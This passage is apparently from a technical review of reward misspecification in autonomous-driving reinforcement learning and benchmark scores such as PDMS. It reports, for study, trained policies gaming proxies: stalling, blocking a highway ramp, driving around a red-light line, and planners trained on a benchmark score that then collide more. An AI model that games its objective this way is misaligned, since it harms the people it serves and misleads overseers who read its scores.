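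Jaeger and colleagues replaced these hints with one main quantity, the percentage of the route completed. The reward at each time step t is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the car speeds, drives uncomfortably or comes too close to a collision. A serious infraction, such as a collision, ends the trip. T is a final penalty of 1 point for a collision or a red light, and 0 for anything else. A perfect trip earns 100 points, and no amount of waiting at lights can add to that.

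When each update to the policy used 256 samples of driving, the simple reward led to a driving score of 21, against 34 for Roach's reward. (The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.) With 1,024 samples per update, the simple reward led to a score of 38 and Roach's to a score of 2. On many routes the policy trained on Roach's reward had stopped driving, because a stationary car still earns points for its position and heading. Designers fear that heavy collision penalties will make a car stop like this, but here the cause was reward terms meant to help the policy early in training.

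Larger updates made it practical to train on many simulators at once. A policy trained with the simple reward on 300 million samples scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach as originally trained, and it hit pedestrians on far fewer trips. A planner built from hand-written rules scored 73, though it had advance information about the test scenarios. All the tests were in simulation, and the software was given the true positions of other road users instead of having to detect them with sensors.

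The new reward function still includes a term for lane position. The car earns full points on the centre line of its lane and none on the lane marking. Without this term, the policy learned to drive but ignored lanes. The term multiplies the points for progress, so leaving the centre line at worst cancels the points for a few metres. Passing a parked van therefore remains worthwhile if the rest of the route lies beyond it. For nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues allowed the car half a metre either side of the centre line, because parked cars can make the exact centre a poor place to drive.

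The *CaRL* reward is simple enough to test whether it ranks a crash above staying parked. Without discounting, a successful trip earns 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 49, which is 50 for progress minus a collision penalty of 1. A car that never moves earns 0, since the simulator ends its trip after 90 seconds with no further penalty. The reward function therefore fails the test by ranking the crash higher, as do seven of the nine in the survey. Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small because a larger one would discourage an untrained policy from setting off.

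The consequences are clearest for a car stuck halfway along its route. If it stays there, it earns nothing more. If it pushes on, it earns another 50 points by arriving, or loses 1 by crashing immediately. With a probability q of crashing, pushing on is the better choice whenever

50(1 − q) − q > 0

which holds for any q below 98%. Waiting usually clears the way in real traffic, and in training Jaeger and colleagues discounted later rewards by 1% per step, which makes distant progress worth less and the immediate penalty relatively larger. The reward function does rank a complete, faultless trip highest, as they intended. It ranks imperfect trips badly, and a car in difficulty has only imperfect trips to choose from.

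Jaeger and colleagues' reward function for nuPlan passes the test because of a change made for another reason. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early lost no reward by crashing, so policies drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every moment without a terminal infraction, worth 60 of the 100 points over a full scene. A parked car now earns 60, and a car that crashes halfway through the scene earns 49.6. The indifference point is a success rate of (60 − 49.6)/(100 − 49.6), or about 0.21, so driving still scores better than parking for a policy that crashes on three trips out of four. At 100 metres per scene, the threshold is about 76 metres per collision.

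### Self-play and the red light loophole

Another way to deal with uncertain weights is to train with many sets of them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator developed at Apple in which one policy controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian. The policy learns by driving among copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. The reward function encourages reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and it penalizes harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop signs. The software draws each road user's weights at random and gives them to the policy as inputs, so some simulated drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. After training, engineers can change the car's driving style by changing the weights it receives.

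The full training run covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. The policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks and averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. That is far safer than any threshold in the survey, even though the reward includes hints of the kind that Knox and colleagues criticised. With enough practice, a policy may become good enough that it rarely has to choose between progress and a collision. However, the simulated traffic consisted of copies of the same policy, so the 3 million kilometre figure is weak evidence of how often it would crash among people.

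*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for driving like a human. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of recorded human driving. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards. Self-play may not be essential. In *DriveZero* (2026), policies trained by self-play had twice as many training updates as one trained alone in mixed traffic, but did about as well on average.

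In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the GIGAFLOW approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a policy about a tenth of the size. Their reward function gives 0.25 points for each waypoint along the route. At the setting they use for testing, the penalty for a collision is 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. Ignoring the smaller terms, a trip of eight waypoints (about 560 metres) at 50 km/h earns 2.0. A crash halfway earns 1.0 − 2.4 = −1.4, which is correctly worse than the 0 earned by a parked car. On a trip three times as long, however, a crash halfway earns 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6, which is better than staying parked, because the points for progress add up with distance and the collision penalty doesn't.

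The policy scored about 30 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW had scored 93. Part of the gap came from traffic lights. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and penalises a car for crossing it. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by pulling into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the intersection when the light changes.

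Sisask and colleagues' reward function had no penalty for driving over stop lines or yield lines, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish between them and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. The resulting policy ran stop signs in CARLA. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, there was nobody the car needed to yield to, and in another 24%, the car did yield but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

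## Why stronger optimisation can make a wrong objective worse

More training made GIGAFLOW's policy safer despite the hints in its reward function, but designers can't rely on that. If an objective mismeasures what people want, a weak policy may still behave well because it can't find the highest-scoring behaviour, whereas a stronger policy finds it. This risk matters more now that engineers train some planners directly on a benchmark score.

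### The highway merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied the problem on a simulated highway where cars from an on-ramp merge into traffic. The simulator, Flow, extends the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. A trained policy controls the few remaining cars. It sets each car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

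The researchers' true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. They trained the policy on a proxy, the average velocity of all the cars, and then scored it on the true objective. They repeated this with neural networks of many sizes.

The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the main-road cars slightly. The larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average velocity rose. But the average commute became much longer, because the people in the stopped cars stayed stuck.

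A small example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose 18 cars are on the main road and 2 are on the ramp, and each has 1 km to travel. (The numbers are illustrative, and a stuck car counts as taking 600 seconds.)

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of main-road cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Mean speed | 19.5 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Mean travel time | 52 s | 96 s |

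The 600-second figure is arbitrary, but any figure above 157 seconds makes stopping worse on average. Stopping raises the mean speed only because so few cars are on the ramp. If 5 of the 20 cars were on the ramp, the two options would give the same mean speed, assuming the cars' speeds didn't change. With more than 5, merging would give the higher mean.

Mean speed is a reasonable proxy for travel time at ordinary speeds. It fails near a standstill, because travel time is distance divided by speed. Over a kilometre, a main-road car that speeds up from 20 to 25 m/s saves 10 seconds. A ramp car that slows from 15 to 10 m/s loses 33 seconds, and one that slows from 6 to 1 m/s loses 833. All three changes count equally towards the mean speed because each is 5 m/s.

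### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues built nine wrong objectives across four simulators, which covered traffic, the response to Covid, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy contains the right terms but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, it may penalise acceleration too little, although hard acceleration raises carbon emissions.
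- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures the same idea by a different quantity, such as congestion by average velocity instead of commute time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right quantity in too small an area or over too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Three of the four traffic proxies failed, meaning that the true score fell as the networks got larger:

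| Kind of error | Traffic proxy | Did the true score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Wrong weights | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Wrong concept | Average velocity replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Wrong scope | Counts velocity only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |

Across all four simulators, five of the nine proxies failed, four of them suddenly.

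These are all errors in the score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates such errors from gaps in the training environment, where the score may be reasonable but the policy finds a glitch or omission that lets it avoid the task. The policy that drove around the end of a simulated red light exploited such a gap. So did some of the Atari policies, which found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it collected points for staying alive. Designers usually have to rewrite a bad score, whereas they can repair a simulator. But the boundary is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task. Engineers could fix the red-light loophole by extending the line across the road or by penalising driving in the oncoming lane.

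### Sudden changes in behaviour

The true score often dropped at a particular network size, above which the policy blocked the ramp instead of merging. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. Extrapolating from the true scores of smaller networks would not have predicted the drop, and an engineer watching only the proxy would have seen an improvement.

Network size is only one source of optimisation strength. In another traffic test, the researchers kept the size fixed and rounded the policy's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy score roughly unchanged but lowered the true score. In the Atari game, both scores rose early in training, but then the true score fell while the proxy score kept rising. A team could therefore cause a failure without changing the objective, by upgrading a car's computer or controls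 or by training for longer.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. For the merge with the velocity proxy, the trusted policy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units. Given one problematic policy and one acceptable policy, two of the three detectors picked out the problematic one only 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The third did so 71% of the time, but it did worse than the others on some of the other traffic tasks, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

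### Why almost any proxy can mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how strongly a training algorithm optimises it. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Average velocity is hackable because it ranks blocking the ramp above merging.

Their main result is that, over all possible policies, a proxy avoids this only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or is useless because it gives every policy the same score. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin before each trip. Suppose that the proxy and the true objective never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then one policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two gives a mixture of them,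 and changing the weight changes the mixture. Any other policy ties with some mixture on the true objective and with some mixture on the proxy. Suppose the first mixture uses the best policy on 60% of trips and the second uses it on 70%. A 65% mixture would then beat the other policy on the true objective but lose to it on the proxy, which contradicts the starting assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two objectives rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that cannot toss a coin at the start and stick with the result.

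Harmless simplifications of an objective exist when the choice is limited to a finite list of policies. One example is a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. If it earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the reward never ranks a worse result above a better one. If it earns a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. The simplification is harmless here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the reward includes. A driving objective that counts seconds saved but leaves out crashes breaks that condition.

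The researchers acknowledge that their definition is strict, because a single pair of wrongly ranked policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never produce either policy. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it does not predict that a particular car will go wrong.

### When to stop training

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why a true score may rise at first and then fall. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each policy is then a point, and all the possible policies together fill a solid with flat faces. An objective is a direction through this solid, and policies further along in that direction score higher.

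The proxy and the true objective point in somewhat different directions. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true score if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a face and must turn and slide along it. This still raises the proxy score, but it may lower the true score. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk that the true score falls grows as training continues. In the merge, a similar turning point would come when smoother merging can no longer raise the average speed and only keeping cars off the main road can.

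This picture leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose that the designer doesn't know the true objective but is confident that its direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the next step of training makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it could make an angle as large as φ + θ with the true one. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the step might lower the true score. The proxy score rises in proportion to cos φ, so training should stop when

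gain in proxy score per unit of change in policy < sin θ × the highest possible gain

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain per unit of change falls below half its maximum. If the proxy is more accurate and θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until this gain falls to about 17% of the maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial worlds, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, using pairs of random reward functions as true objectives and proxies. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it halts training as soon as the score might fall on any objective within the angle θ of the proxy. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. If the true objective lies further from the proxy than the designer believed, the guarantee no longer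 holds, and the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. The researchers suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true objective, which for a car would mean asking people to assess a sample of its driving.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Another approach is to keep the policy close to behaviour that people already trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a *base policy*, which imitates the simulated human drivers in their version of the merge experiment. Their true objective is short commutes, and their proxy is again average speed. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true objective under the base policy, and they define reward hacking as the trained policy doing worse than the base policy on the true objective.

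Under human-like driving, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. The correlation disappeared once the policy was trained on speed, because the policy learned to stop indefinitely on a ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. In effect, the designers had checked the proxy only in situations that ordinary driving produces.

Pan and colleagues had instead found a negative correlation between average velocity at the merge and the true objective, although most of their proxies correlated positively with it even when they failed. This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' result because a correlation depends on the behaviour used to measure it. Pan and colleagues used whole simulated runs by their own policies, taken from very early in training and from later, while Laidlaw and colleagues used individual moments of human-like driving. A team that validates a proxy on recordings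 of human drivers is checking it as Laidlaw and colleagues did, and could approve a proxy that would fail Pan and colleagues' check.

The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* limits how much damage a policy can do if it stays close to the base policy:

gain in true score ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The correlation r must be positive, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy distributes its time over situations and actions. It grows quickly when the new policy often does what the base policy rarely does. As an illustration, suppose r is 0.8, ordinary drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp, and a new policy spends 10% of its time there. That change alone adds about 10 to χ², so the proxy score would have to rise by about 1.9 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed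 any improvement. If χ² were only 0.25, the threshold would be 0.3. If ordinary drivers never stop on the ramp, the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a training method that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They report the median true score over five training runs, in thousands, where a score closer to zero means shorter commutes:

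| Policy | True score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

With the penalty, training on the flawed proxy captured about 84% of the improvement available from training on the true objective. However, the researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true score, which a designer who needs a proxy may be unable to measure. The choice matters because behaviour again switched abruptly between good and bad. The median was −1.15 at a strength of 0.00004, −1.35 at 0.00002 (though the five runs varied enormously), and −54.35 at 0.00001.

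A cautious designer can still get some benefit. In this simulator, the strength prescribed by the theory is never above 0.0002, whatever the correlation. At that setting, the policy scored −1.85, better than the base policy. A variant that compared only the situations a car got into, ignoring its actions, scored −2.46 at the same setting, slightly worse than the base policy.

A simpler penalty compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation. It did nearly as well in the traffic test, with a best score of −1.29, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties of this type can't guarantee an improvement in general. Small differences in action can add up. A car that brakes slightly more than a human driver at each moment can end up stationary, a situation the human driver would never have reached.

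Even the better penalty may guarantee only that the policy does no worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the theorem guarantees no improvement. Staying close to human driving also rules out manoeuvres that humans never attempt, including any that would be safer.

### Limits of the experiments

Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be wrong, so their failure rate of five in nine isn't an estimate of how often objectives fail in industry. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test a remedy, so they adjusted their training settings to make sure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. These experiments show that such failures can happen and that staying near a trusted policy can prevent them, but they give little indication of how common the failures are.

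Some wrong objectives did no harm. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true objective. Larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. The traffic proxy that penalised acceleration too little also counts as harmless in the main results, but this is less certain. When one of the researchers labelled policies for the detection test, he or she marked most of those trained with wrong weights in the traffic simulator as "problematic". The labels compared policies with one another, so they may reflect a poor score at every network size rather than a decline as the networks grew.

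Whether a proxy has failed also depends on which objective the researchers call the true one. In the glucose simulator, Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true objective and the patient's health risk as the proxy. Their larger networks reduced the health risk further but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true objective and a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin. The merge experiment involves a similar but less controversial choice. Most drivers had a faster trip when the ramp was blocked, but this counts as a failure because the true objective includes the few who were stuck.

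The merge is also much simpler than a real road. Its simulated humans follow a formula, and nobody sounds a horn, drives around a stopped car or calls the operator. The failure caused delay, and the experiment did not measure injuries. People would soon notice a car parked on a highway ramp, but a policy that made cars merge a little too late or leave slightly too small a gap could be in use for months before anyone noticed a pattern.

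## When a benchmark score becomes the training target

Unlike Pan and colleagues, the designers of the *Predictive Driver Model Score* (PDMS) set out to build a good proxy. PDMS is the score for NAVSIM, a public benchmark made from recorded drives. Researchers first used the score to compare planners, but many teams now also train on it, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They usually start with a policy that imitates human drivers. In a common method, the policy proposes several plans for each recorded scene, software scores them, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely.

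### How the score works

The planner receives sensor data and the car's recent motion, and outputs eight positions covering the next four seconds. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), there are about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. A simulated controller steers a simulated car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

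NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it causes any other collision. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. Time to collision and comfort are pass-or-fail tests. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route as a fraction of the distance a reference planner covers.

In an example with illustrative numbers, two plans avoid collisions, stay on the road and pass the time-to-collision test. The first scores 0.9 on progress but fails on comfort, so its total is (4.5 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.79. The second scores only 0.8 on progress but ranks higher because it passes on comfort, which brings its total to (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92.

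In practice, comfort rarely affects which plan scores higher. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that planners failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of cases. If both plans in the example pass, the faster one scores 0.96 and the slower one 0.92. Progress therefore often determines how safe plans rank against each other.

Recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, according to Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*. They get full marks on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and almost all of the 5.2 points they lose are for progress. A planner can therefore beat the human score only by covering more ground in four seconds than the human did. Yang and colleagues list one planner, EvaDrive, at 94.9.

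A crash reduces the score for its scene to zero, but the benchmark averages over scenes, so a planner that crashes more often can still score higher if it makes more progress. Raising progress by 0.05 in every scene adds about 0.02 to the average, which offsets a crash in roughly one scene out of 44 if each of those scenes would otherwise have scored 0.92. Ye and colleagues report a small example of this. They trained a planner first on PDMS and then on a stricter safety reward, and it scored 91.8, against 90.2 for an earlier version trained with safety first. Its progress mark was higher than the earlier version's (88.9 against 83.7), but its marks for collisions (98.6 against 98.9) and time to collision (95.5 against 96.6) were lower. Across 12,000 test scenes, the lower collision mark means a few dozen more collisions.

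Progress also dominated the first stage of that training, when Ye and colleagues trained on PDMS alone. The policy learned to drive forward aggressively, and collisions and road departures increased so much that PDMS itself fell below its starting value. By Ng's test, this was a failure of the training algorithm, since the score correctly ranked the aggressive policy below the initial policy.

Pass-or-fail tests also reward plans that only just pass. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 8,192 candidate trajectories in every training scene and noted that high-scoring ones tend to lie at the edge of what the safety tests allow. They trained a model to produce trajectories for a requested score. At first, requesting a higher score made the plans more aggressive and worse overall. They reduced the problem by giving the model a time to collision for each moment of the plan instead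 of a single pass-or-fail result, and by adding a little noise to the progress and total scores during training.

### Driving on the wrong side of the road

PDMS gives no weight to driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this by shifting safe plans sideways into an oncoming lane without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both versions avoided collisions, stayed on the drivable area and did equally well on the other terms. The shifted plans travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic on average, and their mean score differed from the originals' by about 0.00002.

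Trained planners drifted the same way. ReCogDrive first learns to imitate human drivers and then trains on PDMS. In the smaller version of this planner, the second stage raised PDMS from 0.863 to 0.905 but lowered compliance with driving direction from 0.980 to 0.967. The planned paths also became much more jagged, but this hardly affected the score because the simulated controller smooths each plan before the software scores it. NoRD, another planner trained on PDMS, improved both its score and its compliance with driving direction, though it started from a much lower score of 0.738.

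The second version of NAVSIM has an extended score, EPDMS, which adds several of the missing terms. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give its weights in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

History comfort takes the car's recent motion into account, and extended comfort compares the motion in consecutive plans. The score also doesn't count a violation if the human driver committed it too. This avoids penalizing a planner for a mapping error or a necessary detour, but it also means a planner isn't penalized for copying a human's mistake.

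The second version also has a two-stage test. The software first scores a plan from the recorded scene, then scores new plans from synthetic images of places where the first plan might have led. On this test, training ReCogDrive on PDMS no longer made a clear difference. The smaller ReCogDrive model scored 0.278 before the training and 0.270 after, a gap that could be chance, and its first-stage score for extended comfort fell from 0.764 to 0.329. NoRD still improved, from 0.178 to 0.257.

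### A higher score and more collisions

PDMS is an *open-loop* test, meaning that a plan's consequences never affect what the planner faces next. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives in simulation, and each action changes the situation it plans for next. Some papers call PDMS closed-loop because it simulates four seconds of driving, but the planner plans only once.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Toyota's North American research arm and the University of North Texas, compares the two kinds of test directly. The researchers adapted a publicly released planner to a new car and a new city, using recordings from 13.2 kilometres of downtown driving. They first trained it to imitate the human driver, and then trained it on an extended PDMS that also covers stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

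For the closed-loop test, a video model generated what the front camera would show as the car moved. The planner drove through 90 four-second events, replanning every 0.53 seconds. An event counted as a success if the car did not collide, leave the road, break a traffic rule or stall.

| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 10.0% |
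| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, then the score of each plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Imitation, then closed-loop training in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then the researchers' repair | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Training on the score of each plan gave the best open-loop result and the worst closed-loop result. The planner succeeded less often than the publicly available version and collided almost three times as often. Most of the open-loop gain came from comfort. The progress score fell slightly, from 0.908 to 0.896, so the planner had not simply learned to favor progress.

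The fall in success rate from 84.4% to 78.1% amounts to about six of the 90 events. The sampling error on a single success rate is about four percentage points, so this drop would be weak evidence on its own. A second run of the experiment gave stronger evidence: when the researchers skipped imitation and trained the released planner directly on the score, success fell from 82.2% to 62.6% and collisions rose from 4.4% to 24.8%.

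### Excess speed in the first half-second

Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to a reward that scores all four seconds of a plan, although the car carries out only the first half-second before replanning. An error at the start of a plan therefore matters far more on the road than in the score.

The researchers looked for such an error by giving each planner fixed camera images and varying only the input for the car's current speed. They measured how much the planned speed in the first segment exceeded that input speed. The excess was 0.18 metres per second for the released planner, 0.64 after imitation and 0.70 after training on the score.

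They also checked whether the score would penalise such an excess. For 300 training images, they made the first segment of the human driver's trajectory 1 metre per second faster, leaving the path and all later speeds unchanged. The score changed by less than 0.001 on average. Training on this score would therefore do almost nothing to correct a planner that starts each plan too fast.

In an open-loop test, the excess occurs once, and the rest of the plan can make up for it. In closed-loop driving, the car speeds up slightly, and the planner then makes a new plan from the higher speed, with the same excess at the start. If nothing counteracted it, an excess of 0.7 metres per second repeated over seven plans would add about 18 km/h in under four seconds. This is an illustrative upper limit, since a planner will often slow down when it gets close to something. Each plan might include sensible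 braking in its third second, but the car switches to a new plan before then.

The excess barely grew between imitation and training on the score, from 0.64 to 0.70, yet collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. The explanation therefore accounts better for why the reward failed to fix the fault than for why collisions increased. Something else in the training probably contributed to the increase.

In an earlier paper, Zhu and colleagues found a related pattern in other planners. They tested the planners on 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half-second, using either a simulated controller to carry out the plans or playback, which moved the car exactly as planned. For the planner Qwen-Drive, training on a reward similar to PDMS raised the closed-loop score by 0.136 with the controller but lowered it by 0.388 with playback. Under playback, the car left the road 111 times after this training,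 up from 26. Both sizes of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal, while NoRD's score rose with both methods.

In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans showed the car slowing down. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed for the next half-second than the previous plan had set for that moment. Before the training, this happened in one scene. Playback is less realistic than running with a controller, since real cars have one. The reversal still matters to anyone moving a planner to another vehicle, because a gain that depends on one controller may disappear with a different one.

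### The repair, and a result that points the other way

The fix in *Beyond the Benchmark* keeps nearly the same scoring formula but applies it to a simulated drive. The software carries out the first half-second of a plan, updates the car's speed and position, and gets a new plan from the planner. It repeats this for a few seconds, then scores the resulting drive. The camera images still come from the recording, which is a reasonable approximation while the car stays close to the recorded path.

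The researchers also multiply the score by a factor that depends on how human the first segment is:

reward = score of the resulting drive × (0.5 + 0.5h)

Here h is 1 if the change of speed in the first segment is within 1 metre per second of the range that human drivers show in similar conditions. It falls to 0 as the gap from that range grows from 1 to 2 metres per second. It is also 0 if the segment causes a collision or leaves the road. After this training, the excess speed was −0.07 metres per second, and the planner succeeded in 95.2% of events.

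Most of the improvement came from scoring the resulting drive, which raised success to 94.4% without the human factor. The method is also faster, taking 0.9 seconds for each practice drive compared with 17 seconds with generated video. The repaired planner's open-loop score was 0.785, so a leaderboard based on that score would rank it below the version that collided six times as often.

The researchers repeated the comparison on NAVSIM's public data, with EPDMS as the reward and 180 test events. This time, training on each plan's score raised success from 88.3% after imitation to 89.6% and cut collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%. With the repair, success reached 90.9%. The same type of reward helped slightly on one set of roads and hurt on another. An engineer could not have predicted this from the open-loop scores, which rose in both cases.

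All of this took place in simulation, where other road users followed their recorded paths, and the researchers were evaluating their own remedy. The video model does not seem to have caused the failures, because the human driver's recorded trajectory completed all 90 events when the researchers ran it through the same simulation. But the events were short, and the released planner had already failed an open-loop test in half of them, so the percentages don't indicate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic.

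### Predicting closed-loop driving from open-loop scores

PDMS looks better when it is used to compare finished planners. Wang and colleagues at Bosch gathered published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop results across seven planners.

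Among the parts of PDMS, progress predicted the closed-loop score best, with a correlation of 0.83, while collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, and Bench2Drive's own score is largely the share of the route completed. The lower correlation therefore does not mean that collisions matter less.

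A planner called SafeDrive scored best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranked third on PDMS but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop rank to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of Bench2Drive behind these figures reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so that explanation is doubtful.

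Eight planners are a small sample, but even a reliable correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with the Toyota result. Wang and colleagues compared different planners, while the Toyota group compared one planner before and after training on the score. Similarly, in Laidlaw and colleagues' merge experiment, average speed tracked short commutes until a policy was trained on it. Two versions of the released planner that had been trained on the score were each compared with the original. On test events where the closed-loop outcomes differed, the open-loop score was higher for the more successful planner only 43% and 49% of the time. When the resulting drive was scored instead, as in the repair, the more successful planner scored higher 73% and 69% of the time.

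*Driving on Memory* (2026) also found that good open-loop results can fail to carry over to closed-loop driving. It tested planners that have no cameras. They fell much further behind a planner with cameras in closed-loop driving than in open-loop tests, even over the same few seconds. One reason is that an open-loop test gives the planner the human driver's true speed and acceleration, which reveal a good deal about what the driver was about to do. In a closed loop, the planner gets this information only once.

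NavSafe-∞ is a closed-loop benchmark with photorealistic images and 280 safety-related scenarios based on real drives. *AutoAgent0* (2026) explains that each scenario starts with two seconds of replayed driving and continues until the car succeeds, fails or runs out of time. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive, which scores about 0.86 on PDMS, succeeded in 29.4% of the scenarios. The two figures are not directly comparable because the scenarios are harder than NAVSIM's. The same paper also describes a test in a different closed-loop simulator, where a judge trained on open-loop quality chose among a planner's candidate plans. Using the judge increased progress and reduced off-road driving, but collisions rose slightly.

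According to Yang and colleagues, the BridgeSim study attributes the gap to two causes. The car's cameras show views unlike those it trained on once it leaves the recorded path, and the training objective differs from what closed-loop driving requires. The Toyota experiment suggests that the views matter less over a few seconds, though they could matter much more over a whole trip. In that experiment, training with regenerated images led to a success rate of 93.0%, no better than the 95.2% achieved with the original recordings and an updated speed and position.

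### Loopholes in a score based on human ratings

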